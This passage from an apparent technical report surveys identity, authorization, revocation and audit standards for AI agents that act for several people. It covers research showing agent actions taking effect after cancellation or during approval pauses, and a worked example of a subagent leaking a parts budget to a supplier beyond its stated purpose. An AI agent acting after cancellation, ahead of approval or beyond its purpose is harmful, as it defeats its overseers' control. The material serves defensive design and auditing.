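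A2A gives the company little more information. The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so a client sees the state of its task but not the agent's tools, memory or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). A task can therefore be marked "canceled" while a booking it made remains in another system. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling A2A tasks, says that developers should expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation, but it does not promise that the task will have no further effects.

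Other ways of stopping the agent leave similar gaps, many of which Zhu and Wang list.

| What the company observes | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The server acknowledges the cancellation | The request arrived | The task or its subtasks finish |
| The agent's process ends | One program has stopped | Timers, queued messages and remote tasks carry on |
| The authorization server revokes a token | That server no longer accepts the token | Tokens derived from it still work, and services complete operations they had already accepted |
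| A service reports that it has no open work | Its own queue was empty at that moment | A message already on its way arrives |

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls in six open-source agent frameworks. The tests used small programs without a language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. In all six, at least one kind of tool still took effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled. Python frameworks could generally interrupt a tool that regularly handed control back to the framework, but not one that was busy on a separate thread. On Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, a tool stopped in time only if it kept reporting back to the server, because Temporal delivers cancellations through those reports.

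Approval prompts had a related fault. Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action, but in all five an action running in parallel went ahead during the pause. Rejecting the request afterwards could not undo that parallel action. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the prompt ran before anyone answered, while none of the 694 scheduled for later steps did.

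It is less clear how often this happens in practice. When Khan connected real models to the frameworks, actions went through after cancellation in 215 of 1,200 runs. But in more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. Every action must pass through Khan's remedy, a separate program called SoundGate, which refuses those from cancelled runs. It blocked every failure measured in the study and added about a millisecond to each change, but it works only if the agent has no other route to the outside world.

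Even a perfect permission check can't recall a request that has already passed it. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) sets the cutoff at the moment its system commits a request to permanent storage for sending. If the company revokes Cara's authority before then, the system refuses to send the request. If the company revokes it later, the system blocks further requests but does not cancel the one already submitted, and the company has to find out what happened to it.

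If Ben takes over and authorises a replacement while the outcome of Cara's booking request is unknown, the company may book twice, just as it might have ordered the brackets twice. AID-Guard allows a replacement only after it has evidence that the original request had no effect and has blocked that request from taking effect later. Tong and colleagues tested this with the payment company Stripe. No payment went through twice in 30 races between confirming and cancelling the same payment, or in 10 recoveries from a crash. The method needs a provider that either completes the check and the action in one step or can return the original result when a request is repeated. With other providers, AID-Guard leaves the outcome marked as uncertain and does not retry automatically.

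### Retiring Cara's authority step by step

Zhu and Wang's September 2026 paper combines these problems. Its goal is a state called root-scoped quiescence, in which one person's authority can't cause any new effect at the services on a declared list, and the company has accounted for every relevant effect that a service accepted earlier. The agent may keep working for other people.

The method depends on a record, for each job, of whose authority would be enough. Write Σ(*x*) for the minimal sufficient sets of principals for job *x*, meaning that nobody in a set is superfluous. If either approval is enough for the bookings,

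Σ(bookings) = {{Ben}, {Cara}}.

If the company requires both,

Σ(bookings) = {{Ben, Cara}}.

A plain list of approvers would be the same in both cases. The record also marks one set as selected, meaning the job is using it now. Suppose the selected set for the bookings is {Cara}. Withdrawing her authority then works as follows.

1. The company makes a cut. Each person's authority has a version number in a central ledger, and the cut retires Cara's current version, after which nobody can issue or pass on authority under it. The same entry fixes a list of the services and message channels that her authority could have reached, and of the messages that agents had already sent under it.
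2. The software finds every task, token, timer and queued request whose selected set includes Cara. If she appears only in an unused alternative, the job is unaffected.
3. Each service sets up a barrier, after which it refuses any request that relies on Cara's retired version.
4. The software ends each affected job, lets it expire or moves it to another sufficient set, which Zhu and Wang call rebinding.
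5. Each message in transit gets one recorded outcome.
6. Each service signs a report on its own part, and a verifier combines the reports.

The cut does not stop work that is already authorized, so the company also needs the barriers. If the cut happens at 12:00 and the supplier's barrier goes up at 12:05, the supplier may still accept a booking at 12:02. It must then produce a receipt that identifies the booking and proves that the supplier accepted it before the barrier went up. The supplier determines this from the order of entries in its own log, so there is no need to compare clocks on different companies' machines.

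Messages in transit are easy to lose. The company's scheduling system might send a booking request and then truthfully report that its outbox is empty. The supplier might report an empty inbox a moment before the request arrives. Both reports are accurate, and the booking still goes through. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique identifier and require

messages sent under Cara's authority = messages with a final outcome,

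where the two sides must match identifier by identifier. Equal totals are not enough, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out. The outcome must be that a listed job received the message, that a barrier refused it or that it expired under an enforced deadline.

The verifier returns one of three answers. "Quiescent" means all the evidence is complete and consistent. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something still open, such as a live task. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing, for example because a service has not replied. The verifier never counts a missing reply as a success, however long it has waited.

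### Either approval, or both

When either approval is enough, the bookings can outlast Cara's contract. The software removes every set that contains her:

{{Ben}, {Cara}} → {{Ben}}.

One sufficient set, {Ben}, remains, so the software checks that Ben's authority is current and runs the authorization decision again. If the job is authorized, the software replaces {Cara} with {Ben} in one indivisible step and records a receipt that can't be reused. The booking must stay the same, with no wider effects than before. Changing only the name on the job would not be enough, because the job would still be running on Cara's grant.

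Transferring the job to Ben does not automatically transfer the subagent or the queued request. Each must be included in the same step or get its own receipt. If the request reaches the supplier after the barrier and still relies on Cara's authority, the supplier refuses it and the agent must resubmit it on Ben's authority. If the supplier accepted the request before the barrier, the booking stands and the agent must not repeat it.

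When the company requires both approvals, the same calculation leaves nothing:

{{Ben, Cara}} → { }.

Ben's approval was only half of what the job needed, so the services must refuse a request that includes only his approval. The agent has to stop making bookings. The slots it booked before the barrier remain booked, and the company can decide whether to give them up. To continue the job, the company needs a new authorization, perhaps from Ben and Ana together.

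Mixed rules work the same way. If the company accepts either Ana's approval or the joint approval of Ben and Cara, then

{{Ana}, {Ben, Cara}} → {{Ana}},

and the job can continue, but only on Ana's authority. In general, a job can survive if at least one of its sufficient sets excludes the person who left and everyone in that set still has current authority. A company that wants shared work to survive departures should therefore avoid making any one person necessary, or name a substitute when it writes the rule.

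### Seventeen tests and many assumptions

Zhu and Wang tested their software on 17 cases, and all produced the expected outcome. In the most informative cases, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a request to cancel it and then attempted the action anyway.

| What the software did | Late actions that took effect |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Cancelled the task and made the cut | 1 of 1 |
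| Cancelled the task, made the cut and set up the barrier | 0 of 2 |

The action was already scheduled in every case, so the comparison shows that the barrier stopped it. The barrier also worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded the permissions before the withdrawal. One case moved a job from one principal's authority to another's, and another confirmed that one of the two approvals required for a joint action was not enough.

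A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results. The researchers then altered recorded runs in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the cut, and recalculated all the checksums so that they would not reveal the changes. The checker rejected all 44 because the events were no longer consistent with one another.

The software followed its design in a small set of test cases, but these results do not show that it would work with a real supplier, because everything ran locally and the "effects" were harmless records. Names such as MCP and A2A in the test cases stood for types of service, not actual implementations.

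Zhu and Wang also prove that the verifier never wrongly returns "quiescent", but their assumptions are demanding. The company must have registered every service, message channel and route by which the agent can cause an effect. Every job must have an accurate record of its sufficient sets, and every service must enforce its barrier and report accurately. One unregistered webhook (an address that a service calls automatically when something happens) can make the answer wrong. Few companies could produce such a register today, particularly for agents that discover new services as they work.

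A verifier can't certify a service that reveals too little. Two suppliers might give identical replies even though one has a delayed booking that will still go through. A verifier that sees only the replies can't tell them apart, so it has to answer "indeterminate" for both. This will probably be the usual answer when the supplier offers only an ordinary A2A interface.

Even a "quiescent" result would not undo Cara's earlier bookings or erase what the agent read on her authority. The reading does no harm here, because Ben is allowed to see everything Cara could. If Ana had left instead, the agent might still have budget figures in its context while working for people who are not allowed to see them, and the company would have to restart the job from material without those figures.

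The company can use part of the method without the supplier's help. It can record whose authority each queued item depends on, and set its own file and budget services to reject retired versions. For the bookings, it can ask the supplier which requests under the company's account are still open, and hold back any replacement until the supplier answers.

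## Auditing delegated actions and protecting the people behind them

Withdrawing a person's authority limits what an agent can do next, but a company that has been harmed also has to find out what the agent already did. Suppose that at 9:40 on Monday Ana approves releasing the parts total to the planning channel, and at 9:43 the shared agent reads it. The agent copies the total into the task it gives the scheduling subagent, which includes it in a message to the supplier's agent at 9:52. Every credential involved was valid, but the supplier now knows the company's parts budget and raises its quote.

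### A record of one action

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a common structure for records of what agents do. Their sample record of a single action has room for one person the agent acts for and one earlier event that led to the action. A shared agent needs more, so this record of the 9:52 message adds a list of instructions. It also adds the running instance, the grant, the inputs, a fingerprint of the content and the purpose.

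```json
{
  "event_id": "act-31",
  "trace_id": "trace-81",
  "parent_id": "del-30",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-07T09:52:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": {
    "id": "spiffe://company.example/agents/scheduler",
    "instance": "run-5c1"
  },
  "on_behalf_of": "planning-channel",
  "instructions": [
    { "id": "msg-03", "from": "cara@company.example" },
    { "id": "msg-08", "from": "ana@company.example" }
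  ],
  "delegation_chain": [
    "planning-channel",
    "spiffe://company.example/agents/planning-channel",
    "spiffe://company.example/agents/scheduler"
  ],
  "authorization": {
    "grant": "grant-14",
    "scope": ["supplier.message"]
  },
  "action": {
    "target": "agent.supplier.example",
    "operation": "send_message",
    "inputs": ["act-27"],
    "content_hash": "sha256:9b1f..."
  },
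  "purpose": "ask for delivery dates"
}
```

`act-27` is the earlier record of the agent reading the parts total. An investigator who follows that reference finds Ana's approval, which covered release only to the channel.

An ordinary token log would show that the authorization server issued a token and that the supplier's server accepted it.

| Question | The record above | A typical token log |
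|---|---|---|
| Which agent instance acted? | Run `5c1` of the scheduling subagent | Often only a client identifier that many instances share |
| For whom? | The planning channel | Cara, the token's only subject |
| Under which grant? | `grant-14` | The scope and expiry time |
| On whose instruction? | Cara's and Ana's messages | Nothing |
| Through which agents? | The shared agent, then the subagent | The nested `act` claims, if the token had any and the server logged them |
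| Using what information? | The parts total | Nothing |

The `inputs` field is the hardest to fill in accurately, for the same reason that data-flow labels are awkward with a language model. Here the figure appears word for word, so an investigator can find it by comparing texts, but a paraphrase would be harder to trace.

### Joining the records of several parties

No single record explains the leak. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types, which an auditor reads together.

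| Type | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction record | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | Ana asks for the costs |
| Delegation record | Authority passing from one party to another, with its limits | The shared agent engages the subagent |
| Authorization transition record | A change in permissions and what caused it | Ana's approval adds the parts total for ten minutes |
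| Action record | What an agent did at the point where it took effect | The subagent messages the supplier |

An auditor can work out which permissions were in force at any moment by replaying the authorization transitions in order. The agent was allowed to read the total at 9:43. That permission expired at 9:50, but the total stayed in the agent's context, so the subagent could still send it at 9:52.

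Each party records its own part of a delegated action. The company's chat system records what people typed, the agents' software records delegations, and the supplier's server records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the subagent reports having sent. Every request carries a shared trace identifier, in a web header or inside the token, and each party copies it into its records. An auditor can then match the records without a central system that monitors everything.

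This matching fails if one party doesn't pass on the identifier. Sweeney, an engineer who responded to the proposal, asked for guidance on delegation chains where some steps use cookies, API keys or a company's own session tokens instead of OAuth. If the supplier's agent books a lorry with an API key, the haulage firm's log may identify only the supplier.

### Making changes to the records detectable

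The company might edit its records before a dispute. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer two protections against this, which a company can use separately or together.

Attestation provides evidence of where a record came from. In its weakest form, the agent's software signs its own records. In a stronger form, a separate verifier checks evidence about the machine to confirm which program was running when the action took place and how it was configured.

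A transparency log provides evidence that a record existed and has not changed since. The log only accepts additions, and it issues a signed receipt for each record. Such logs usually combine the records in a Merkle tree. With a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, the log combines four records *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* into one value:

root = H( H(H(*a*), H(*b*)), H(H(*c*), H(*d*)) ).

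The log signs the root. The receipt for *a* contains H(*b*) and H(H(*c*), H(*d*)), so anyone who has *a* can recompute the root. If somebody changes a single character of *a*, the result no longer matches the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the receipt, so a receipt from a log of a million records contains about 20.

The log's operator could still sign two different roots and show each to a different auditor. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial product that addresses this with separately administered witnesses. The witnesses track the signed roots, so they can expose an operator who rewrites or shortens the history. The company's agents send their requests through its gateway, which submits only fingerprints of its logs, and the logs stay in the company's storage. The product also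 records refused requests, which is useful because a log of only successful actions can't show whether a control ever stopped anything.

A receipt can't show that a record was true when the log accepted it, or that nobody left a record out. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want an independent service to make and register the records of important actions before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows. They concede that their design doesn't help when a service refuses to record what happened, or when all the parties collude.

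The document is an individual draft dated 7 September 2026, and its field names are placeholders. It lists the record formats, web headers and auditors' search interface as future work, so two companies that follow it today would probably produce incompatible records.

### The proposal for an IETF working group

*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Birkholz, 2026), circulated on 20 May, proposes a charter for a group called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). The group would produce an architecture, data formats, extensions to protocols such as OAuth, and deployment advice. It would leave auditing policy and compliance rules to others, so even a finished standard would not specify which actions a company must record. Thomas Fossati, another IETF participant, pointed out that the plan overlapped considerably with the work of at least four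 existing groups, including OAuth and WIMSE.

In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether a new group is worthwhile. Kühlewind argued that logs, tracing systems and authorization frameworks each capture part of what happened, but no common method connects them across organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's public history includes no reason.

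The IETF held a session at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda barred presentations of draft solutions and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter. As of 5 December, the IETF did not appear to have announced whether it would form the group.

### Valid tokens and what the principal meant

Even perfect records of authority would not resolve Ana's complaint. A complete chain of valid tokens shows that the action was permitted, but Ana's complaint is that the principals had not meant to allow it. Narrowing the authority at each hop keeps the set of permitted actions from growing, yet the subagent's token for messaging the supplier still permits a message with any content.

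The gap between P and M is wider for agents than for older software. South observes that clicking a button or menu gives a clear, auditable sign of intent, whereas an agent may receive a scanned invoice with a voice command, or a long email thread with a one-line instruction. The agent has to infer from this how much authority the person meant to give. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a related concern from Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov that agents can prove a valid login when nobody has verified what the user specifically intended.

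If the purpose of an action is recorded, an auditor can compare the action with it. The subagent's stated purpose was to ask for delivery dates, which didn't require the parts total. Its message was permitted but went beyond that purpose.

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault or whom to ask for a refund. If the records show that the user's agent requested the cheapest fare but the agency's agent asked the airline's agent for any fare, the user can tell that the agency's agent dropped the condition.

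A purpose that an agent writes after acting is weak evidence, because it can be made to fit whatever the agent did. The company should have the agent state its purpose before it acts, and record that statement with the person's original words. An auditor can then tell whether the agent misunderstood the request or understood it and did something else. Some disputes will remain, since a request for something "cheap" doesn't specify a price and a purpose such as "help with the plan" would cover almost anything.

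It is also unclear what evidence a court or regulator would want. According to Biometric Update, the law of delegation developed around human representatives such as estate agents, and the industry is still working out which evidence to require and when.

### What the records reveal about people

The purpose field, which helps an auditor most, may also reveal the most about the user. Flanagan contrasts a record of someone's visits to airline websites with their full request, which was for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No company involved in the booking needs all of these details, but an identifier that follows the agent between services would let someone collect them, along with the same person's search for affordable housing or retirement planning.

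Removing the content gives only limited protection. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the tracing information alone can show an outside company that a workflow exists, roughly how large it is, how its steps fit together and who took part earlier. Registering only a hash still reveals that an interaction took place and when.

A shared agent can also reveal one principal's private information to another. If Ben asks for the full history of the delivery plan, he may see Ana's private message about replacing the supplier. The company could show each person only the entries they were already entitled to see, but then Ben might not be able to find out why the agent ignored his instruction.

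One remedy is to give each service a different identifier for the same person, called a pairwise identifier. The company could compute them with a secret key K:

HMAC(K, "Cara, supplier") and HMAC(K, "Cara, haulage firm").

The two firms can't match these identifiers with each other, so they can't tell when the same person is abusing both services. The company can link both identifiers to Cara, and other details, such as a delivery address, may still reveal who she is. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest pairwise identifiers where services don't need to match their records. At a company's boundary, they would replace the whole delegation chain with a meaningless reference that only the company can look up. In a dispute with the company, however, the supplier would depend on its opponent to explain the reference.

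Selective disclosure lets the holder of a record reveal some fields and keep the rest hidden. For each field, the recorder computes

hᵢ = H(saltᵢ, nameᵢ, valueᵢ),

where the salt is a long random number, and registers the hashes. To reveal the time of the message, the company gives the auditor that field's salt, name and value, and the auditor recomputes the hash. Without the salt, hiding the parts total would be pointless, because a computer can hash every whole number of euros up to €100,000 in under a second and look for a match. The company must keep the original values for as long as a dispute is possible, since a hash can't be turned back into the text. And whoever chooses the fields may leave out the damaging ones, so an auditor needs the power to demand them.

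The supplier may not need to know about Cara. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority for an action without learning who granted it. The company could sign a statement that the agent may book delivery slots on its account, and the supplier would hold the company responsible. But the supplier couldn't then act on a notice that Cara had left, or check that two required approvals came from different people.

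Flanagan considers liability perhaps the strongest reason to identify an agent, and liability is usually decided after the agent has acted. That favours giving services only proof of authority when a request is made, while the company keeps a fuller record for disputes. Kühlewind and Birkholz would allow sensitive parts of such a record to be encrypted so that only a particular auditor can read them. That auditor could read what Ana, Ben and Cara each told the shared agent in private, so who holds the key matters to all three.

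## What the standards cover and how far they are used

The functions an agent needs to act for several principals include auditing, which has only an early proposal for a standard, and combining permissions, which has no standard. The table shows the status of the standards on 5 December 2026.

| Function | Main specification | Status | Related work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent | `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, which builds on SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth | Working-group draft by 9 September 2026 | WIMSE credentials (working-group last call, July 2026); client ID metadata documents (working-group draft) |
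| Record delegation | OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, RFC 8693 | Final standard, January 2020 | Identity chaining (working-group draft, in the RFC Editor's queue on 21 August 2026); Transaction Tokens (working-group draft, July 2026) |
| Combine several principals' permissions | None | None | Vendors' own rules and research systems |
| Change permissions during a task | Rich Authorization Requests, RFC 9396 | Final standard, May 2023 | Grant management (OpenID Foundation draft) |
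| Revoke access | Token Revocation, RFC 7009, and the Shared Signals Framework | Final standards, August 2013 and September 2025 | Provider Commands (OpenID Foundation draft, September 2025); Global Token Revocation (individual draft, February 2026) |
| Audit actions | Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Individual draft, 7 September 2026 | The proposed AUDIT working group, with no decision announced |

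Even a final standard may not cover several principals. For example, RFC 7009 lets a client revoke its own token, but it cannot remove Cara's authority from a job that Ben also authorised. Zhu and Wang's method can, but so far it exists only as research software.

### NIST's questions and design tenets

NIST did not create OAuth or SPIFFE, but US agencies and many companies follow its guidance on how to use such standards. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products. In February 2026 the center published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project on agents and asked for comments by 2 April. After general questions about how organisations use agents, it asked about five subjects:

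- *Identification.* What information does an agent's identity need, and should it last or change with each task? Should it depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries?
- *Authentication.* What counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how should organisations issue, update and revoke its keys?
- *Authorization.* How can an organisation apply least privilege when it can't predict what the agent will need to do? How does an agent prove its authority for an action, or convey what it intends?
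- *Auditing.* How can agents log their actions and intentions in a form that nobody can secretly alter, and how can an auditor connect an action to a person's authorization?
- *Prompt injection.* Which controls prevent it, and which limit the damage afterwards?

One of the authorization questions is how to establish whether users may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. This is close to the problem of the planning channel. None of the questions is about an agent that takes instructions from several people at once.

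Booth and colleagues said they were considering MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect (a login protocol built on OAuth), SPIFFE, SCIM and NGAC (the graph-based permission model that Tan and colleagues analysed). All six standards existed before the project.

The center received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told a conference that most came with dozens of pages of attachments, Biometric Update reports, and that standards are normally much more mature when the center starts this kind of work. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, says that a summary of the comments is available on a new online resource hub and that the center now reviews feedback continuously. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive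 order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

The project's scope has grown since February. The concept paper covered agents inside enterprises and left out external agents from untrusted sources. NIST has since decided to look at consumer agents too, which is harder because a business has little control over the identity of an agent that its customer brings. NIST says the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is in the early stages of developing agent credentials tied to a user's identity. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

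On 27 October NIST published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they amount to these requirements:

- Each agent has an identity separate from those of its principals, and is accountable under it.
- Investigators can trace the agent back to whoever launched it.
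- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The rules on what an agent may do are separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try.
- Access decisions are deterministic, so the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer.
- The agent's actions go into a tamper-evident record that it can't alter.

The tenets are meant to work together. Preventing a confused deputy, for instance, takes delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions.

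NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. The project is meant to close that gap with demonstrations and, eventually, a practice guide with working examples. Some tenets need few new standards. For example, a company can already keep its policy in a separate engine and query it through AuthZEN. But there is no agreed format for the tamper-evident record, and no dependable way to withdraw access from every agent in a chain that crosses several companies.

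NIST has finished one related document, guidance on protecting the tokens that cloud services accept, which it released on 15 September with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that the final version added references to standards for revoking tokens and sharing security signals. The guidance deals with AI only in high-level considerations.

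### Eleven cases that OAuth does not fully cover

NIST's tenets describe what a good system would do. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of what is missing by comparing OAuth and its extensions with eleven situations. The document is an individual draft dated 25 August 2026, written for the IETF's OAuth working group by engineers from China Mobile, Huawei and other organisations. It does not propose a protocol.

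| Use case | What existing mechanisms provide | What is missing, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant plans a picnic over two days | An initial grant and refresh tokens | The reason for a later request; revocation by task; proof that the user approved the final booking |
| A home hub runs a morning routine | Lasting access and narrow scopes | Conditions such as the time of day; revocation of everything at once |
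| A research agent uses its owner's subscription | Delegation to a client | A reliable way to tell the owner, the agent and the service's own AI apart |
| A desktop agent deletes old files | The operating system's permissions | A link between the end of the task and the end of the permission |
| An agent connects to a service with no login page | Static API keys | A first grant with limits and an expiry time |
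| Four agents process an insurance claim | The `act` claim | A verifiable chain; a common claim number; authority over data about third parties |
| An assistant coordinates a group of agents | Tokens for individual members | Limits that the whole group shares; members chosen later; one way to end the group's access |
| Agents update a domain's security records | Agent credentials and a single delegation | A longer chain; a common permission format for this work; a common audit number |
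| A telecom operator combines several providers' services | One cross-domain token at a time | Requests for many permissions at once; context that crosses domains |
| An agent orders from a supplier that doesn't know its company | Nothing listed | Verification without a prior agreement or a call to the buyer's systems |
| A security agent responds to malware | An identity for the security agent | One request that revokes all of a person's tokens; a verifiable record of the response |

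The picnic case is about the delay between an instruction and the actions that follow from it. On Monday Alice asks her assistant to plan a picnic for Saturday. By Tuesday afternoon the assistant has found a park and needs permission to book it, so Alice gets a prompt to approve `parks.book`. The prompt includes no reason for the request, and she can't ask which park it is or what it costs, so she can't rule out phishing. CIBA, which Chen and colleagues don't discuss, would let the assistant reach her on Tuesday without a browser session, but it would not give her verifiable evidence that the request belongs to Monday's task.

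If an earlier grant already covers the booking, Alice instead sees no prompt, and an expensive or irreversible action can go ahead without her approving it. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish authority at the grant layer, which is what an agent may do in principle, from evidence at the execution layer, which is proof that a person approved the details of one action. An access token for booking parks gives the agent authority, while a signed approval of this park, on this date, for $25 would be evidence. Chen and colleagues add that agents can now click "Approve" themselves, so the evidence has to come from something the agent can't operate, such as a fingerprint scan.

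In the group case, agents at different companies share a limit of the kind Song and colleagues propose. Suppose a user lets a travel assistant spend 100 units on a trip, and the assistant gives the flight to one agent and the hotel to another. Dividing the limit in advance keeps the total within 100 but rules out some trips the user would accept. If each agent gets 50 units, the flight agent can't buy a 70-unit ticket even if the hotel costs only 25. A running total that both agents must check would solve the problem, but Chen and colleagues find no standard way for separately run systems to share one.

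Two other cases involve people and software that OAuth does not represent. When an agent processes an insurance claim, the file may describe an injured person who is not the customer and took no part in granting access. OAuth has no common way to record this person or the authority for reading the data. The research agent has a similar problem with AI built into a service. The agent's owner may want to let the database's own summariser read saved papers but not an outside agent, or the reverse. The built-in AI usually doesn't go through the authorization system, so there is nothing to attach the owner's decision to.

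Chen and colleagues overstate some of the gaps. RFC 8693 explains how to nest `act` claims, though they say no standard does. A service still has no way to verify the earlier actors and is not permitted to base its decision on them. RFC 7009 already recommends that revoking a refresh token should also end the access tokens from the same grant, whereas they describe revocation as a slow series of calls, one for each token. Provider Commands and Parecki's draft would both cover all of a user's tokens, though neither is final. Revoking everything that belongs to one task remains unsolved.

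The draft's long list of missing features also leaves out the planning channel, because none of its eleven cases involves several people instructing the same agent.

Chen and colleagues criticize OAuth more harshly than South does in a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. South found OAuth sufficient for an agent that works synchronously inside one trust domain. Most of the harder cases in the table fall outside those limits. The home hub falls within them, but a time condition can be missing even when everything happens in one house.

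In its March response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) attributed part of the problem to deployment. It said that people and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems, while organisations' use of those systems is still maturing. A new specification would not help a company that hasn't implemented the existing ones.

### Extending the standards or replacing them

People who agree about these gaps propose different ways to fill them. NIST and the IETF agent draft propose combining and extending existing standards. Others want credentials that carry their own authority from one system to another, or an entirely new foundation. Galluzzo told the conference that the community was divided between evolution and revolution, and that more people favored evolution.

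Many of the failures now occurring have known remedies, which is the strength of NIST's position. Agents hold static keys, share their users' passwords, and have far more access than they need. Short-lived tokens with narrow scopes and a single intended recipient are already available, as are tokens bound to a key through an OAuth extension called DPoP. A company that adopts these is better protected immediately, whereas a replacement for OAuth would help only after the services the company uses had adopted it too. Replacing OAuth would also leave some problems unsolved, such as agents that run under a developer's own account on a laptop and can therefore act as the developer.

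Spruce Systems (2026), a digital identity company, told NIST that agents lack a way to get identity and capabilities together. It would supply both to the environment in which an agent runs, much as a data centre supplies a program with storage and network access. It argues that this creates a natural point for reviewing the agent's actions without the friction of an OAuth flow for each interaction. In a post about its comments, SpruceID proposes that authorization policies should be signed documents that different systems can check independently. An agent's request for more access should make sense to somebody who reads it later and out of context.

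The case for portable authority is best at first contact. Suppose a manufacturer's agent wants a quote from a supplier that has never dealt with the manufacturer. Chen and colleagues say the supplier has to establish four things:

- an identifiable, accountable organisation runs the agent;
- the agent has authority for this operation, and each agent that passed the authority on could only narrow it;
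- the agent really acts for the employee it names;
- nobody has revoked any of this authority.

Identity chaining requires the two companies' authorization servers to have already exchanged keys, and most token exchanges need the sender's server to be running. A signed credential that contains its own limits could let the supplier check most of the list by itself.

As Reece points out, the supplier still has to learn, through some initial act of trust, that the signing key belongs to the manufacturer. Chen and colleagues accept this, since they ask for infrastructure that both companies have joined independently, and that infrastructure is itself a shared source of trust. Revocation is also harder, as it is with Biscuits. The supplier would have to set a maximum age for its revocation information and refuse requests when the information is older than that.

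Portable credentials, like ordinary tokens, are only as safe as the key that signs them. MeriTalk reports that foreign attackers forged tokens with a stolen commercial signing key, entered US agencies' email systems and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

Hushmesh, a company that is building its own alternative, goes further in a comment below NIST's August post. It argues that an agent inherits every weakness of the organisation that runs it, including its staff, key management and policy systems, and that these dependencies accumulate as agents from different organisations work together. A simple calculation illustrates the point. If each organisation in a chain independently has a 1 percent chance of having been compromised, the chance that at least one of five has been is

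1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

Hushmesh wants cryptographic identifiers that link agents, people, authority and information, so that others can verify these dependencies. The supplier could then refuse a chain that it considers too risky. Verification would not shorten the chain, and a valid signature from a compromised organisation looks the same as any other valid signature.

The Kantara Initiative's experience also gives some support to the view that agents are a new kind of problem. Biometric Update reports that a Kantara group set out to extend a digital identity risk framework to agents, but found that agents needed a separate one. Agents have no fixed location, may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and are easy to copy. Familiar remedies may still address these risks, and WIMSE already deals with programs that are short-lived, move between locations and run in large numbers.

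Another commenter on NIST's post objects that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. The leak of the parts total showed that this is true, but a portable credential has the same limit.

The two approaches are partly compatible, because OAuth does not prescribe a format for access tokens and a company could use a portable credential as one. Chen and colleagues propose extensions of this kind. In one, an agent with a key-bound token would derive a narrower token for a subagent's key without calling the authorization server. In another, Transaction Tokens would gain a standard way for each agent to reduce the permissions before passing them on. Inside one company, where the authorization server is nearby and everybody already trusts it, there is little reason to replace the existing standards. The advocates of portable authority are right that those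 standards lack something needed between companies with no prior relationship. Neither side's proposals would determine what the shared agent may show to Ana, Ben and Cara together.

### How deployed agents authenticate

MCP adopted OAuth as its main way of authorising agents, but Chen and colleagues report that services and MCP servers with no authorisation system are common, either because they are older or because their developers never added one. To connect an agent to such a service, a user's only practical option is usually to copy a static API key into the agent's settings. The key lasts a long time and gives complete access, and the user can no longer see it after setup. Chen and colleagues, who work with these systems, call this the de facto practice but don't give a count.

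Surveys supply numbers, but weaker ones than they appear to be. In the survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders that Biometric Update cited, 46 percent still authenticated agents with shared API keys. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 1,600) ≈ 2.4 percentage points.

The larger uncertainty is whether the respondents resemble other companies, and a bigger sample wouldn't remove it. The figure also counts respondents rather than agents, so a company with one forgotten test agent on a shared key counts as much as a company with thousands of such agents. A company that uses shared keys for some agents may use OAuth for others. The remaining 54 percent did not necessarily give each agent its own identity, since an agent can also use a person's login or a general service account.

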